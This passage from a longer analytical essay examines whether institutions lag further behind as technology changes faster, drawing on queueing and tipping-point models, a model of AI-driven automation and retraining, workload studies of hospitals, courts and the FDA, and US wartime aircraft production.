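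Social Security, the US public pension system, is one of their examples and closely resembles the shop's problem. After major amendments in 1939, Congress made only two minor changes in eleven years, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In 1950, Congress raised benefits by 77 percent and extended the system to many more people. Consumer prices had risen by more than 70 percent since 1939, so most of the increase made up for inflation.

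Jones and colleagues did not measure the pace of the events that these institutions were responding to, so their data can't provide a value for e. But their list of costs helps show where the analogy fails. It includes the costs of reaching an agreement, carrying it out and gathering information, as well as what they call cognitive costs, which arise because people don't realize they need to make a decision. The menu-cost model assumes that the decision-maker always knows the size of the gap. That is true of a shopkeeper in a hyperinflation, but a legislator may not know that a law is out of date.

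The shopkeeper also pays for the update and loses money by waiting. Legislators, by contrast, bear the effort and political risk of passing a new law, while most of the harm from an outdated one falls on other people. They will therefore act as if B were smaller than it is and wait longer than the public would want. If they feel a constant share of the harm, the elasticity doesn't change. If they feel nothing until a disaster reaches the newspapers, the length of their delay will depend more on when disasters happen than on the formula.

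Irreversibility is a more serious problem because it could reverse the sign of the response. A shop that raises a price too far can correct it the following week, but legislators who expect to be stuck with a law for decades have a reason to wait until they can see where the technology is going. Faster change can make that harder to see, so they might sensibly wait longer as the pace rises. The menu-cost model cannot represent this case because its e always lies between −1 and zero.

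Some official acts are much more like a price change than a statute is. An agency can usually reissue or withdraw non-binding guidance on its own authority. A numerical threshold, such as the size at which a company must start reporting to a regulator, is also easy to revise if the law lets the agency change it. Updates can even be automatic. Under a 1972 law, Social Security benefits have risen automatically with consumer prices since 1975, so the government now calculates increases that previously required new legislation.

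Emergency orders are fast and temporary, like price changes, but they can be hard to defend in court. OSHA issued an emergency standard for asbestos in November 1983, and a federal appeals court struck it down four months later.

The easier acts also tend to be weaker. Guidance isn't binding, so it often counts as a first response but not as a working one. An agency can adjust a threshold only after a legislature has passed a law containing one. Automatic increases work for pensions because Congress knew in 1972 what it wanted benefits to follow and had an official index of it, but legislators can't tie a rule to a hazard that nobody has identified yet. For routine revisions of guidance and thresholds, −2/3 is a reasonable first guess. The price data offer no comparable support for using it for new statutes, treaties and agencies.

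A price change also takes almost no time, while an agency's update may take a year of work. At the tenfold pace in the example above, the best interval between updates would be 1.29 years, so the agency could finish each one before starting the next. At a hundredfold pace, the best interval would be a little over three months, and the agency would have to work on three or four updates at once. The model doesn't limit how many updates the agency can work on at the same time.

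## Models in which faster change overwhelms an institution

Staff at real agencies can work on only so many things at once. In models that include this limit, faster change can lengthen the lag, making e positive. The amount of harm depends on whether the institution keeps working normally as its backlog grows and whether it can recover afterwards.

### A simple queue

Imagine an office with a single team that decides cases in order of arrival. Its capacity is ten cases a year, but both the gaps between arrivals and the time each case takes vary at random. In the standard queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

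**1 / (capacity − load)**

as long as the load is below capacity. (The formula assumes that arrivals are independent of one another and that the time left on a case doesn't depend on the time already spent.)

| Load (cases a year) | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases | Lag elasticity (e) | Time to clear a surge of ten extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 years | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
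| 9 | 1 year | 9 | 9 | 10 years |
| 9.9 | 10 years | 99 | 99 | 100 years |

Raising the load by 10 percent, from 9 to 9.9, makes the wait ten times as long. At a load of ten or more, the backlog grows without limit.

Cases can wait even when the load is below capacity, because they arrive in bunches and the team can't save idle days from a quiet month for a busy one. If cases arrived at regular intervals and all took the same time, none would wait. The closer the load is to capacity, the fewer spare days the team has to catch up.

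If the load rises in proportion to the pace of technology, e equals the average number of undecided cases, so e is close to zero in an office with little to do. Doubling the load from one case a year to two lengthens the average wait only from about 41 days to 46, so the office would seem to have a fixed lag.

An office also takes a long time to reach the averages in the table. One that starts with no undecided cases and a load of 9.9 would have only about ten after its first decade. Its lag would be about one year, a tenth of the long-run figure, so even ten years of records would greatly understate the problem.

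Adding capacity changes the result. Suppose the load rises tenfold, from 9 to 90, but the office has ten equally fast teams that take cases from one shared pile. The average wait falls from a year to about two months, which makes e about −0.8. The larger office copes better because one team is often free while another is busy. In this model, faster change lengthens the lag only if capacity grows too slowly.

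### When a backlog slows the work

The queueing formula assumes that people work equally fast and equally well no matter how many cases are waiting. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, dropped that assumption. They began with the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people. A diversion, a drifting cloud, narrow runways and garbled radio messages had repeatedly interrupted one of the crews. None was especially unusual, but the crew had to deal with all of them in a short time.

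In the model, unresolved interruptions accumulate, and people who handle one wrongly have to deal with it again. Stress is the speed at which people need to work, divided by their normal speed:

**stress = pending interruptions / (time allowed × normal rate)**

**actual rate = normal rate × f(stress)**

The function f first rises with stress and then falls. While f is rising, a larger backlog makes people work faster, which shrinks the backlog. Rudolph and Repenning call this a balancing loop. Once stress passes the peak, a larger backlog makes people slower and more prone to error. This can start a reinforcing loop in which the backlog grows and slows them further.

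Some invented numbers show how the two loops interact:

| Cases pending | Cases resolved per day |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 |
| 16 | 9 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 25 | 6 |

If eight cases arrive each day, a backlog of eight is steady. If the backlog surges to 16, the office resolves nine cases a day and gradually returns to eight pending. Above a tipping point of 20, it resolves fewer cases than arrive, so the backlog keeps growing and the office never recovers on its own. If nine cases arrive each day, the steady backlog rises to ten and the tipping point falls to 16. The margin between them therefore shrinks from twelve cases to six, and at ten arrivals a day it is zero.

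Rudolph and Repenning tested their model with a one-minute surge in arrivals. When arrivals doubled, stress raised the resolution rate and the system soon returned to normal. When arrivals rose by 120 percent, the resolution rate rose briefly and then fell. By about the seventh minute of the simulation, it was below the ordinary arrival rate, and the system collapsed permanently. By contrast, an ordinary queue always clears a temporary surge eventually if its usual load is below capacity.

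Ordinary variation in the arrival rate can also cause a collapse. In one simulation, the system coped with random changes in the rate. With twice the variation around the same average, it ran for more than fifty minutes and then failed within a few minutes. Even at the lowest level of variation that Rudolph and Repenning tried, repeated simulations lasted from 78 to 15,000 minutes. An institution's long record of coping is therefore weak evidence that it has much margin left.

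The model covers only familiar problems, for which the organization already has a suitable response. New technologies often bring unfamiliar problems, which can need the opposite treatment. Unfamiliar problems call for stopping to rethink, but in an overloaded organization the time spent rethinking adds to the backlog and can cause the collapse.

Psychologists also dispute the stress curve, which they call the Yerkes-Dodson law after a 1908 study that gave mice electric shocks of different strengths as they ran through a maze. Critics doubt that the result carries over to other settings and find the idea of "stress" too vague. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies that don't find the curve often concern chronic stress over weeks or months, while studies of urgent tasks tend to support it. That is a reasonable defense of applying the model to a cockpit crew, but it weakens the case for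 applying it to a regulator, whose overload usually lasts for months or years.

A tipping point requires only that unresolved matters pile up and that a large enough pile slows the work, so it can occur without the psychology. An agency with calm staff could meet both conditions if applicants kept phoning about late decisions and the staff responsible for those decisions had to answer the calls. Hiring, sorting cases by importance and handling similar cases together all raise the tipping point, but Rudolph and Repenning argue that none of them removes it.

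### A target that moves too fast

An institution can also fail because the policy it needs changes faster than it can follow, even without a surge or a pile of separate cases. This is called *rate-induced tipping*, and Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) studied it with the climate in mind in *Tipping points in open systems*. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain it with a ball lying in a valley. If the valley moves slowly, the ball stays near the bottom. If the valley moves fast enough, the ball ends up on the far side of the neighboring hill and rolls away, even though the valley is still just as deep.

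One of Ashwin and colleagues' examples is the equation

**dx/dt = (x + rt)² − m**

For an institution, x could be the state of its rules, t the time, r the pace of the technology and m a positive constant. If the technology stopped changing at any moment, the rules would settle at x = −rt − √m and return there after a small disturbance. This target moves downward at speed r as the technology changes. The rate of change of x is a square minus m, and a square is never negative, so x can never fall faster than m. If r is greater than m, the rules can't keep up, even though a stable target exists at every moment.

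If r is less than m, the rules follow the target at a constant distance of √m − √(m − r). The table gives the results for m = 1. Recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 percent of its original size.

| Pace (r) | Steady gap | Lag | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 5.0 |
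| 1.01 | none | none | none |

Between the first row and the fourth, the pace rises about tenfold but the lag less than doubles. A further 2 percent increase in pace makes it impossible to keep up.

The failure can also take a long time to show. At a pace of 1.01, rules that start on target take about 30 units of time to fall hopelessly behind. For about 28 of those, the gap stays between half a unit and two units, so an observer could easily conclude that the institution was coping.

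An institution that is already behind can only keep up with slower change. If it starts 1.5 units from the target, it can't follow a pace above 0.75, although it could have followed a pace of 0.9 if it had started closer.

Ashwin and colleagues also describe a simpler system that corrects a constant share of the gap per unit of time and fails once the gap reaches a certain size. Its steady gap is proportional to the pace, so its lag is constant and e is exactly zero until it fails. Past data that seem to support the fixed-lag answer could therefore come from an institution close to breaking down.

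Ritchie and colleagues give a human example from the British electricity grid. Controllers had prepared for high demand after a football semi-final in 1990, but the match went to extra time and penalties. When it ended, demand rose so quickly that the controllers had little time to react, and the country narrowly avoided a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the danger came from how fast demand rose, since the controllers had expected a high peak.

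There is much less reason to trust the equation as a description of a legislature. Ashwin and colleagues mention economics and the social sciences only as possible applications, and Ritchie and colleagues present their own simple models as a guide to the kinds of behavior that can occur, not as quantitative predictions. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on such sudden shifts, notes criticism that writers on social tipping points use the term too liberally. For an institution, m would be the fastest it can revise its rules, and the equation gives no way to measure that speed.

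In the equation, slowing change to just below m is enough to save an institution that isn't too far behind. More complicated systems may need change to slow further. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* concludes that slowing environmental change may not save an ecosystem unless the pace falls almost to zero.

### Workers who leave for good

Fast change can do lasting harm even if the institution survives it. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper published in April, Levy Yeyati (2026) modeled workers who lose routine jobs to AI and need retraining. The same share of jobs eventually disappears in the model at any speed of adoption, so any difference in the outcome comes from speed alone.

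Let a be the share of this automation that has already happened. It follows an S-shaped curve,

**da/dt = κ a (1 − a)**

where κ is the adoption speed. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/κ years. The number of unemployed workers, U, then changes according to

**dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ) U**

Here Φ is the rate at which workers lose their jobs, ρ is the rate at which unemployed workers complete retraining and find new jobs, and μ is the rate at which they give up and leave the labor force. With Levy Yeyati's numbers, ρ is 0.20 a year and

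**μ = 0.02 + 0.12 q − 0.15 w**

or zero if that is negative. The congestion index q is Φ/(ρU), the number of people entering the retraining system for each person completing it. The wage in non-routine jobs, w, starts at 1 and falls as retrained workers compete for those jobs. Long queues and low wages therefore both make people more likely to give up.

If automation eventually takes 35 percent of jobs, the model gives these results:

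| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption speed (κ) | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Time from 10 to 90 percent of the automation | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak job losses, as a share of all workers | 1.3% a year | 8.8% a year |
| Workers who leave for good | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Final non-routine wage, compared with the start | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Fast adoption more than doubles the number of people who leave. It also leads to higher wages in the end, because fewer people remain to compete for jobs. A government that looked only at wages could mistake fast adoption for the better outcome.

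The paper describes the retraining system as having finite capacity, but the equations don't limit how many people it can retrain. However many people are waiting, 20 percent of them complete retraining each year. Crowding does harm only by discouraging people, so the result depends heavily on the formula for μ. The model also assumes that nobody who leaves ever returns.

Levy Yeyati calculates that the best adoption speed is 0.36 and compares it with an illustrative market speed of 0.90. But the paper's range for the market speed, based on surveys of AI adoption, is 0.3 to 0.6, so the market could already be close to the best speed. The best speed also depends on how much harm society attributes to each permanent exit. Levy Yeyati lists the gap between the market speed and the best speed as the target for calibrating that harm, so the size of the gap isn't independent evidence that adoption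 is too fast.

The general policy conclusion is more robust than the numbers. Better retraining raises the optimal speed of adoption, so a government can reduce the harm by expanding retraining capacity as well as by slowing adoption. Capacity also depends on who is waiting to retrain. In *Too Old to Adjust. Aging and the Speed of Automation Adoption* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), older workers complete retraining less often and give up more easily, so the same institutions cope less well as the workforce ages.

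### Whether slow periods can warn of overload

In the menu-cost model, behavior during slow periods does not show how strongly people would respond to faster change. Slow periods can also give no sign of an approaching overload, depending on what the institution records.

The simple queue offers the best chance of a warning. Its team is idle for a share of the time equal to 1 − load/capacity. With a capacity of 10, that is half the time at a load of 5 and a tenth of the time at a load of 9. Anyone who knows the load and the idle share can therefore calculate the capacity long before the office reaches it. In practice, staff may stretch their work to fill quiet days, which would make capacity look smaller than it is. The time needed to clear past surges is a useful second measure because it rises well before the load reaches capacity.

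Warning signs are harder to read in Rudolph and Repenning's model because performance improves as trouble approaches. They suggest looking for a rising backlog together with a resolution rate that first rises and then falls, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. Until the rate falls, people learn that a little more effort always works. The average wait also gives little warning. In the invented example above, it rises only from one day when eight cases arrive daily to 1.2 days when ten arrive, the most the office can handle.

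The table suggests that an institution's slower recovery from small disturbances can warn of rate-induced tipping. As the pace rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the recovery time grows more than ninefold, while the lag grows by less than 80 percent. But in the simpler system with a constant lag, the recovery time is also constant, and neither measure gives any warning.

Scientists often look for slower recovery indirectly. When a system recovers slowly, the effects of disturbances accumulate, so its state varies more (higher variance) and each measurement is more like the previous one (higher autocorrelation). Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, simulated a randomly disturbed system in which the pace of change rises to a peak and then falls. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the pace peaked, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards.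 Tipping was also most likely after the peak, so the warning could still come before tipping, but too late to prevent the fastest change.

Results from other models are mixed. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reports that autocorrelation and variance both rose before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of Atlantic Ocean circulation. In a model of cloud cover, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) found no upward trend in autocorrelation for any variable and an upward trend in variance for only one. Both statistics also need many regular measurements, and an agency that issues one or two rules a year can't supply them. They might work better for a benefits office that decides thousands of claims a week.

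Levy Yeyati's model has no threshold, and extrapolating from slow periods would overstate the harm from fast adoption. Permanent exits rise from about 3 percent of workers at an adoption speed of 0.05 to 6.8 percent at 0.15. A straight line through these two points would give 39 percent at a speed of 1.00, which is more than the share of workers whose jobs are at risk, while the model gives 14.7 percent. The most useful early warning sign would be job losses outpacing completed retraining.

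Testing any of these signals against famous institutional failures would be misleading. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) points out that tests on past climate shifts use only cases where the system is known to have tipped, and cites evidence that such warnings produce more false alarms in systems that tip purely by chance. A fair test for institutions would have to include agencies whose backlogs grew and then shrank.

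## Experiments and statistics on work under load and deadlines

In the simple queue of the previous section, people work at the same speed however many cases are waiting. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, they first speed up under pressure and then slow down. Studies in laboratories, a hospital, courts and a drug regulator show how quickly and how well people work when more work arrives or a deadline approaches, though none of them measured the pace of a technology.

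### Overload in cells and people

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist James G. Miller argued that living systems of every size respond to too much information in much the same way. As input rises, output keeps up at first, then levels off at the system's capacity and finally falls toward zero. He based this on experiments with nerve cells and people, but thought it also held for whole societies.

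*A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload* (Taylor, 1971) reviewed this work for Canada's Department of Communications. In one of the experiments, Brock, Coombs and Eccles sent electrical pulses into a cat's motor neuron, a nerve cell that controls muscles, and recorded which pulses produced a response. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Pulses in per second | Pulses that produced a response | Pulses out per second |
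|---|---|---|
| 28 | every one | 28 |
| 42 | every second one | 21 |
| 61 | every third one | about 20 |
| 91 | every fourth one | about 23 |

Output dropped by a quarter when the cell first fell behind, then hardly changed while the input more than doubled. These figures fit the leveling off in Miller's curve better than its fall toward zero.

An experiment with people gives more support to the idea that performance falls under heavy load. Alluisi, Muller and Fitts projected numerals on a screen and asked people to respond to each one. As the numerals came faster, people made more errors, and the amount of information they passed on correctly leveled off and then declined. But results of this kind depended heavily on the task and on practice. In another experiment, people at first responded more slowly when any of four lights might come on than when only two might, but the difference disappeared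 with enough practice. An office's capacity probably also depends on how familiar its staff are with the work.

Miller listed seven ways in which overloaded systems cope. A licensing office, for example, can omit some inputs (leaving letters unanswered), make errors (deciding cases wrongly), let inputs queue (building up a backlog), filter out the less important ones (taking urgent cases first), respond more crudely (applying one rough standard to everybody), use several channels at once (bringing in extra staff), or escape the task (declaring that a matter lies outside its powers).

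Of these responses, only queuing reliably lengthens the recorded lag. An overloaded office can still report a short average lag, because its statistics omit the matters it ignores and record rushed decisions as quick even when they are wrong.

There is less evidence that output collapses in groups and organizations. Taylor mentions one institutional case, in which order processing at the American Stock Exchange broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled. Bergström (1995), in *Information input overload, does it exist?*, gave seven individuals and five groups of students simple mathematical problems, with less and less time for each. Both individuals and groups became confused at a critical rate, but their output then rose slowly instead of falling to zero. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a collapse at higher rates.

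The psychologist Donald Laming made a more basic objection, which Taylor accepts. Miller borrowed the idea of channel capacity from communications engineering, where it means the most that a line can carry with the best possible coding. Nobody had shown that people in these experiments used the best possible coding, so their errors don't prove that they had reached their capacity. Similarly, a backlog doesn't prove that an agency has too few staff, because a clumsy application form could also cause it.

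### Noticing that something has changed

Participants in overload experiments are told what to respond to. In real life, someone first has to notice that the situation has changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports three experiments on how well people do this, run at the University of Chicago with 40, 32 and 50 participants.

In the first experiment, a computer drew red and blue balls from an urn with mostly red ones. Before any draw, it might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. After each draw, participants estimated the chance that the switch had happened. They knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, and they earned more for better estimates.

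Massey and Wu varied how clear the signals were and how stable the system was. The main color made up 90 percent of each urn in the clearest condition and 60 percent in the noisiest. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2 to 20 percent. One blue ball therefore meant very different things. If the first ball was blue in the clearest and least stable condition, the correct estimate was

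**(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1) = 69 percent**

In the noisiest and most stable condition, the same calculation gives 3 percent. Participants adjusted for these differences, but not nearly enough. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect* because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. They predicted that people would underreact most when signals are clear and change is frequent, and overreact most when signals are noisy and change is rare.

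The third experiment shows this pattern most plainly. Participants only had to predict the color of the next ball, so they should have switched to blue once the new urn became more likely than the old one. They first predicted blue when the chance of the new urn was on average only 11 percent in the noisiest and most stable condition, but 90 percent in the clearest and least stable one. Some of the delay in the latter condition was unavoidable, since a single blue ball could raise the correct estimate well past 50 percent.

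The first experiment gives less clear evidence. After a blue ball in the clearest and least stable condition, the typical estimate rose by 11.6 percentage points instead of the correct 23.1. In the opposite condition, it rose by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall in points was larger in the first case, as Massey and Wu predicted, but it was slightly smaller as a share of the correct revision. In the second experiment, Massey and Wu chose the draws so that the correct final estimate was between about 40 and 60 percent in every condition, which rules out random error as the explanation. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between conditions still went in the predicted direction.

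A higher chance of a switch is the closest thing in these experiments to faster technological change. If officials behave like the participants, they will notice changes sooner when changes become more common, though by less than they should, and they will raise false alarms when changes in their field are rare. Massey and Wu give a business example of each mistake but caution that such stories prove little. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. In the late 1980s, Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips that never became the dominant one.

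Experience helped the participants only a little. System neglect was strongest in the first quarter of the session but persisted to the end. Officials have a harder task than the participants did, because nobody tells them how likely their field is to change soon.

### A hospital under load

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied two very different jobs in one large US teaching hospital. They used records of about 17,000 trips by transporters, who move patients around the building, and of 2,740 patients who had heart or chest surgery between 2003 and 2006.

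For transporters, load was the share of them who were busy. An average trip took just under 13 minutes, excluding the wait for a transporter. When load rose by 20 percent, trips took about 3 percent less time, an elasticity of −0.17. Kc and Terwiesch controlled for the route, the equipment, the time of day and the individual transporter, so the result doesn't simply reflect easier trips at busy times.

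For surgery patients, load was the share of the unit's beds in use, and time was the length of stay from admission to discharge, which averaged 13 days. The response was far stronger, with patients leaving about 20 percent sooner when load rose by 10 percent. That estimate depends on allowing for how busy the unit had recently been. Without that allowance, the elasticity weakens from about −2.1 to −0.6.

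The speed-up didn't last. Kc and Terwiesch measured *overwork*, meaning how far load had exceeded its usual level over the previous four hours for transporters and the previous week for the surgery unit. Overwork made both jobs slower. Their estimates can be combined to show the effect of a busy spell:

- With transporters' load ten percentage points above average, trips are about 1.5 percent shorter. After four hours, overwork makes them about 0.9 percent longer, which removes more than half of the gain.
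- With the surgery unit's load one percentage point above average, stays are about 2.6 percent shorter. After a week, overwork makes them about 2.3 percent longer, which removes nearly all of it.

Patients also died more often after the unit had been overworked. About 6.8 percent of surgery patients died in the hospital. When overwork rose by ten percentage points, which was unusual in this unit, the death rate rose by an estimated 2.2 points, or nearly a third. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 90 percent higher odds of death.

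Current load, by contrast, had no statistically significant effect on deaths in the hospital, but it did lead the unit to discharge patients early. Each day earlier that a patient left raised the odds of dying within the next 30 days by about 14 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of patients died in that period, however, and the extra risk was less than one in a thousand.

The two jobs complement each other as evidence. A surgery unit can shorten a stay by sending the patient home too soon, and hospitals may have a financial reason to do so, since US insurers generally pay a fixed amount per diagnosis and an empty bed can take a new patient. Transporters have to finish each trip, so they must have worked faster. But the hospital kept no record of their mistakes, such as taking a patient to the wrong place.

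### What a small speed-up does to a queue

Even a 3 percent saving on a 13-minute trip can matter a great deal near capacity. The office in the previous section's first example could decide ten cases a year. Suppose its staff work at that rate when five cases arrive each year, and their speed rises with load at the same elasticity as the transporters' speed. Capacity becomes 10 × (load / 5)^0.17, and the average time to a decision changes as follows.

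| Load (cases a year) | Time to a decision at a fixed speed | Time to a decision with the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 years | 0.2 years |
| 9 | 1 year | about 0.5 years |
| 9.9 | 10 years | about 0.75 years |
| 11 | the backlog grows without limit | about 2.3 years |

A modest extra effort shortens the wait from ten years to nine months. But it raises the breaking point only from 10 cases a year to about 11.5, and the wait would show little sign of trouble until load was close to that point.

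The calculation also assumes that staff can keep up the extra effort forever. If they tire as the hospital's staff did, working faster can clear a temporary surge but can't support a permanently higher load. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later study of several hospitals, found that as occupancy increased, patients' stays first became longer, then shorter, then longer again once employees could no longer make up for the load by working harder. The study estimated that the hospitals could have saved up to $138 million over 23 months by bringing in flexible staff at busy times.

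### Slovenian courts and their judges

Adding staff is also the usual remedy for slow courts. Simple statistics can't show whether it works, because a ministry may send judges to courts where cases are already piling up. In *Court output, judicial staffing, and the demand for court services*, Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and colleagues (2012) studied Slovenian courts of first instance, which hear cases before any appeal. They compared each court with itself over time and used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in staffing or caseload not caused by the court's own performance.

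Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues found that the number of judges had no effect on how many cases a court resolved in total, but that judges resolved more cases when more were waiting. The researchers attribute this to effort.

The result contradicts the simple queue model, in which extra teams let an office handle a heavier load. If a new judge adds nothing to total output, the existing judges must be resolving fewer cases than before. The courts would then have had spare capacity even while Slovenia was struggling to make its judicial system work effectively. A court's past output, like OSHA's, shows only the minimum it can do.

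People can wait longer even when a court resolves more cases. The average time to resolve a case is roughly the number of pending cases divided by the number resolved per year, so a court with 1,000 pending cases that resolves 1,000 a year takes about one year. If pending cases double and the court resolves 50% more per year, the average rises to about one year and four months. The wait stays the same only if the number of cases resolved per year rises in proportion to the number pending.

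The number of resolved cases also doesn't show whether judges decided them well. Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and colleagues (2012), who studied individual Slovenian judges in *Judicial Incentives and Performance at Lower Courts*, point out that conclusions about judges in one legal system don't automatically apply to another. There is even less reason to assume they apply to a regulator, which may have no plaintiffs pressing it for a decision.

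### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines put pressure on each decision even when the total load is steady. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA substantial fees in return for a promise of faster reviews. By 2008, the agency's goal was to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months of application, or within six months for priority drugs. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (KFF Health News, 2008) reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Because the FDA had both the fees and the deadlines, we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

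In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. They found serious safety problems in 14 percent of the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline and 3 percent of the others. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if the company later withdrew it or its label received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind the FDA requires.

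The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the agency's own records also omitted many. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005. The first rate was now three times the second, down from nearly five times.

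Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough calculation gives a difference of ten percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 18. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with so few drugs, a handful of further corrections would noticeably change its size.

It is harder to tell whether the deadlines caused the problems. Hurried reviewers may overlook warning signs, but reviewers may also approve straightforward drugs early and use all the available time on drugs they have doubts about. Those drugs would cause more trouble later even if nobody had rushed. A 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and other co-authors again linked time limits to safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the study left out obvious confounding variables (other differences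 between the drugs that could explain the result) and that its data contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral.

Even if the deadlines caused some safety problems, they may have done more good than harm, because patients benefit when a useful drug arrives a year earlier. A count of black box warnings doesn't measure that benefit.

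The FDA has since tried to go much faster. In June 2025, it announced a national priority voucher program that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months. The program saves time partly by having specialists from different offices assess an application together instead of passing it from one office to the next. Companies also submit the manufacturing details and a draft label before the rest of the application, so some of the work happens before the official review period begins. Comparing two months with ten therefore overstates the time saved.

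The first approvals under the program came in late 2025, too recently for a fair comparison of safety, because serious side effects may emerge only after a drug has been on sale for years. The vouchers also cover a small number of drugs chosen as national priorities. The FDA may review these drugs faster by making others wait, as OSHA delayed other standards when it shifted attention to one, and the voucher drugs' own review times would not show that delay.

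### Whether faster work is worse work

Hospital staff and Slovenian judges produced more when more work was waiting. The evidence that people speed up under load is strong for periods of hours or days, which is a reason not to treat every lag as fixed. The studies agree much less about quality. In experiments like Miller's, people made more errors as soon as the pace became too fast. In the surgery unit, a high current load did no clear harm, but a week of overwork apparently did. The FDA evidence suggests harm from deadlines, though the cause is disputed.

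Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how long the pressure lasted. People can work harder for a day without much loss of quality, but they can't sustain the extra effort. The transporters tired within hours and the surgery unit within a week, so an agency that has been short of staff for three years may have no extra effort left to give.

Nearly every organization records when a task began and ended, but few record whether it was done well. Some failures, such as deaths and drug withdrawals, are easy to count, but a poor judgment may look the same as a good one in the statistics. A lack of evidence that quality fell in courts or regulators is therefore weak support for fast work there, because nobody was measuring quality well.

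### From routine cases to new rules

Hurrying can speed up a transporter's whole job but only the officials' part of a rulemaking, because studies, hearings and lawsuits take as long as before. If that part takes two years of a seven-year rulemaking and officials do it 20 percent faster, the rule arrives less than five months sooner.

Routine cases also create a visible load. A patient needs a bed or a plaintiff files a claim, and somebody complains about the wait. The arrival of a new technology doesn't create a case for the agency that ought to regulate it, so officials can leave it off the agenda for years without any backlog appearing. What Miller calls omission is therefore much easier for people who make rules than for people who handle cases. An institution may respond strongly to visible load and not respond at all to a hazard that nobody has brought to it.

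Surgeons and judges have handled many similar cases, but someone writing the first rule for a new technology has no such practice. In the laboratory experiment, the extra lights stopped mattering only after practice. Massey and Wu's participants had to judge only whether the urn had been switched, because they knew exactly what the new one would contain. Regulators often have to work out what has changed as well.

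These studies also cover a narrow range of pressure. In the surgery unit, about 78 percent of the beds were in use on average, and load rarely moved more than ten percentage points from its usual level. Load could not rise more than about 28 percent above that average, because every bed would then be full. Nobody can use that record to predict what happens when work rises tenfold. The stock exchange broke down under a fourfold rise, but that is only one case.

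Finally, mistakes in casework usually affect one person and often come to light quickly. The hospital could find out within 30 days whether a patient discharged early had died. A badly written rule affects everyone it covers, and its faults may take years to appear. An agency that hurries a rule therefore takes a larger risk than a surgery unit that hurries a discharge, unless the law makes the rule easy to change.

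## Wartime mobilization in the United States, 1940 to 1945

American aircraft makers had to cope with a far larger increase in load than the hospital in the previous section, which saw only modest changes. President Roosevelt said at a 1940 press conference that they had been able to build about 600 military planes a month when war broke out in Europe in September 1939. In 1944, they built about 8,000 a month. Factories did most of this work, but the government agencies that had to decide what to build and who would get the steel adapted much less smoothly.

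### The target of 50,000 planes

On May 16, 1940, six days after Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France, Roosevelt called for an air force of 50,000 planes and the production of 50,000 more each year, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *FDR's Fifty Thousand Airplanes* (2009). In 1939, the Army Air Corps had only 1,200 bombers and fighters, many of them obsolete.

Production reached a rate of 50,000 a year in the second half of 1942, a little over two years after the speech. Output in 1944 was about 96,000.

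Mobilization sped up mostly after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025) points out in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that factories had completed only one in twelve of the war's 300,000 aircraft by the time of the attack. The country had also spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense from 1940 to the end of the war. The president's speech was a first response, and the country mobilized at a moderate pace in the nineteen months between the speech and the attack.

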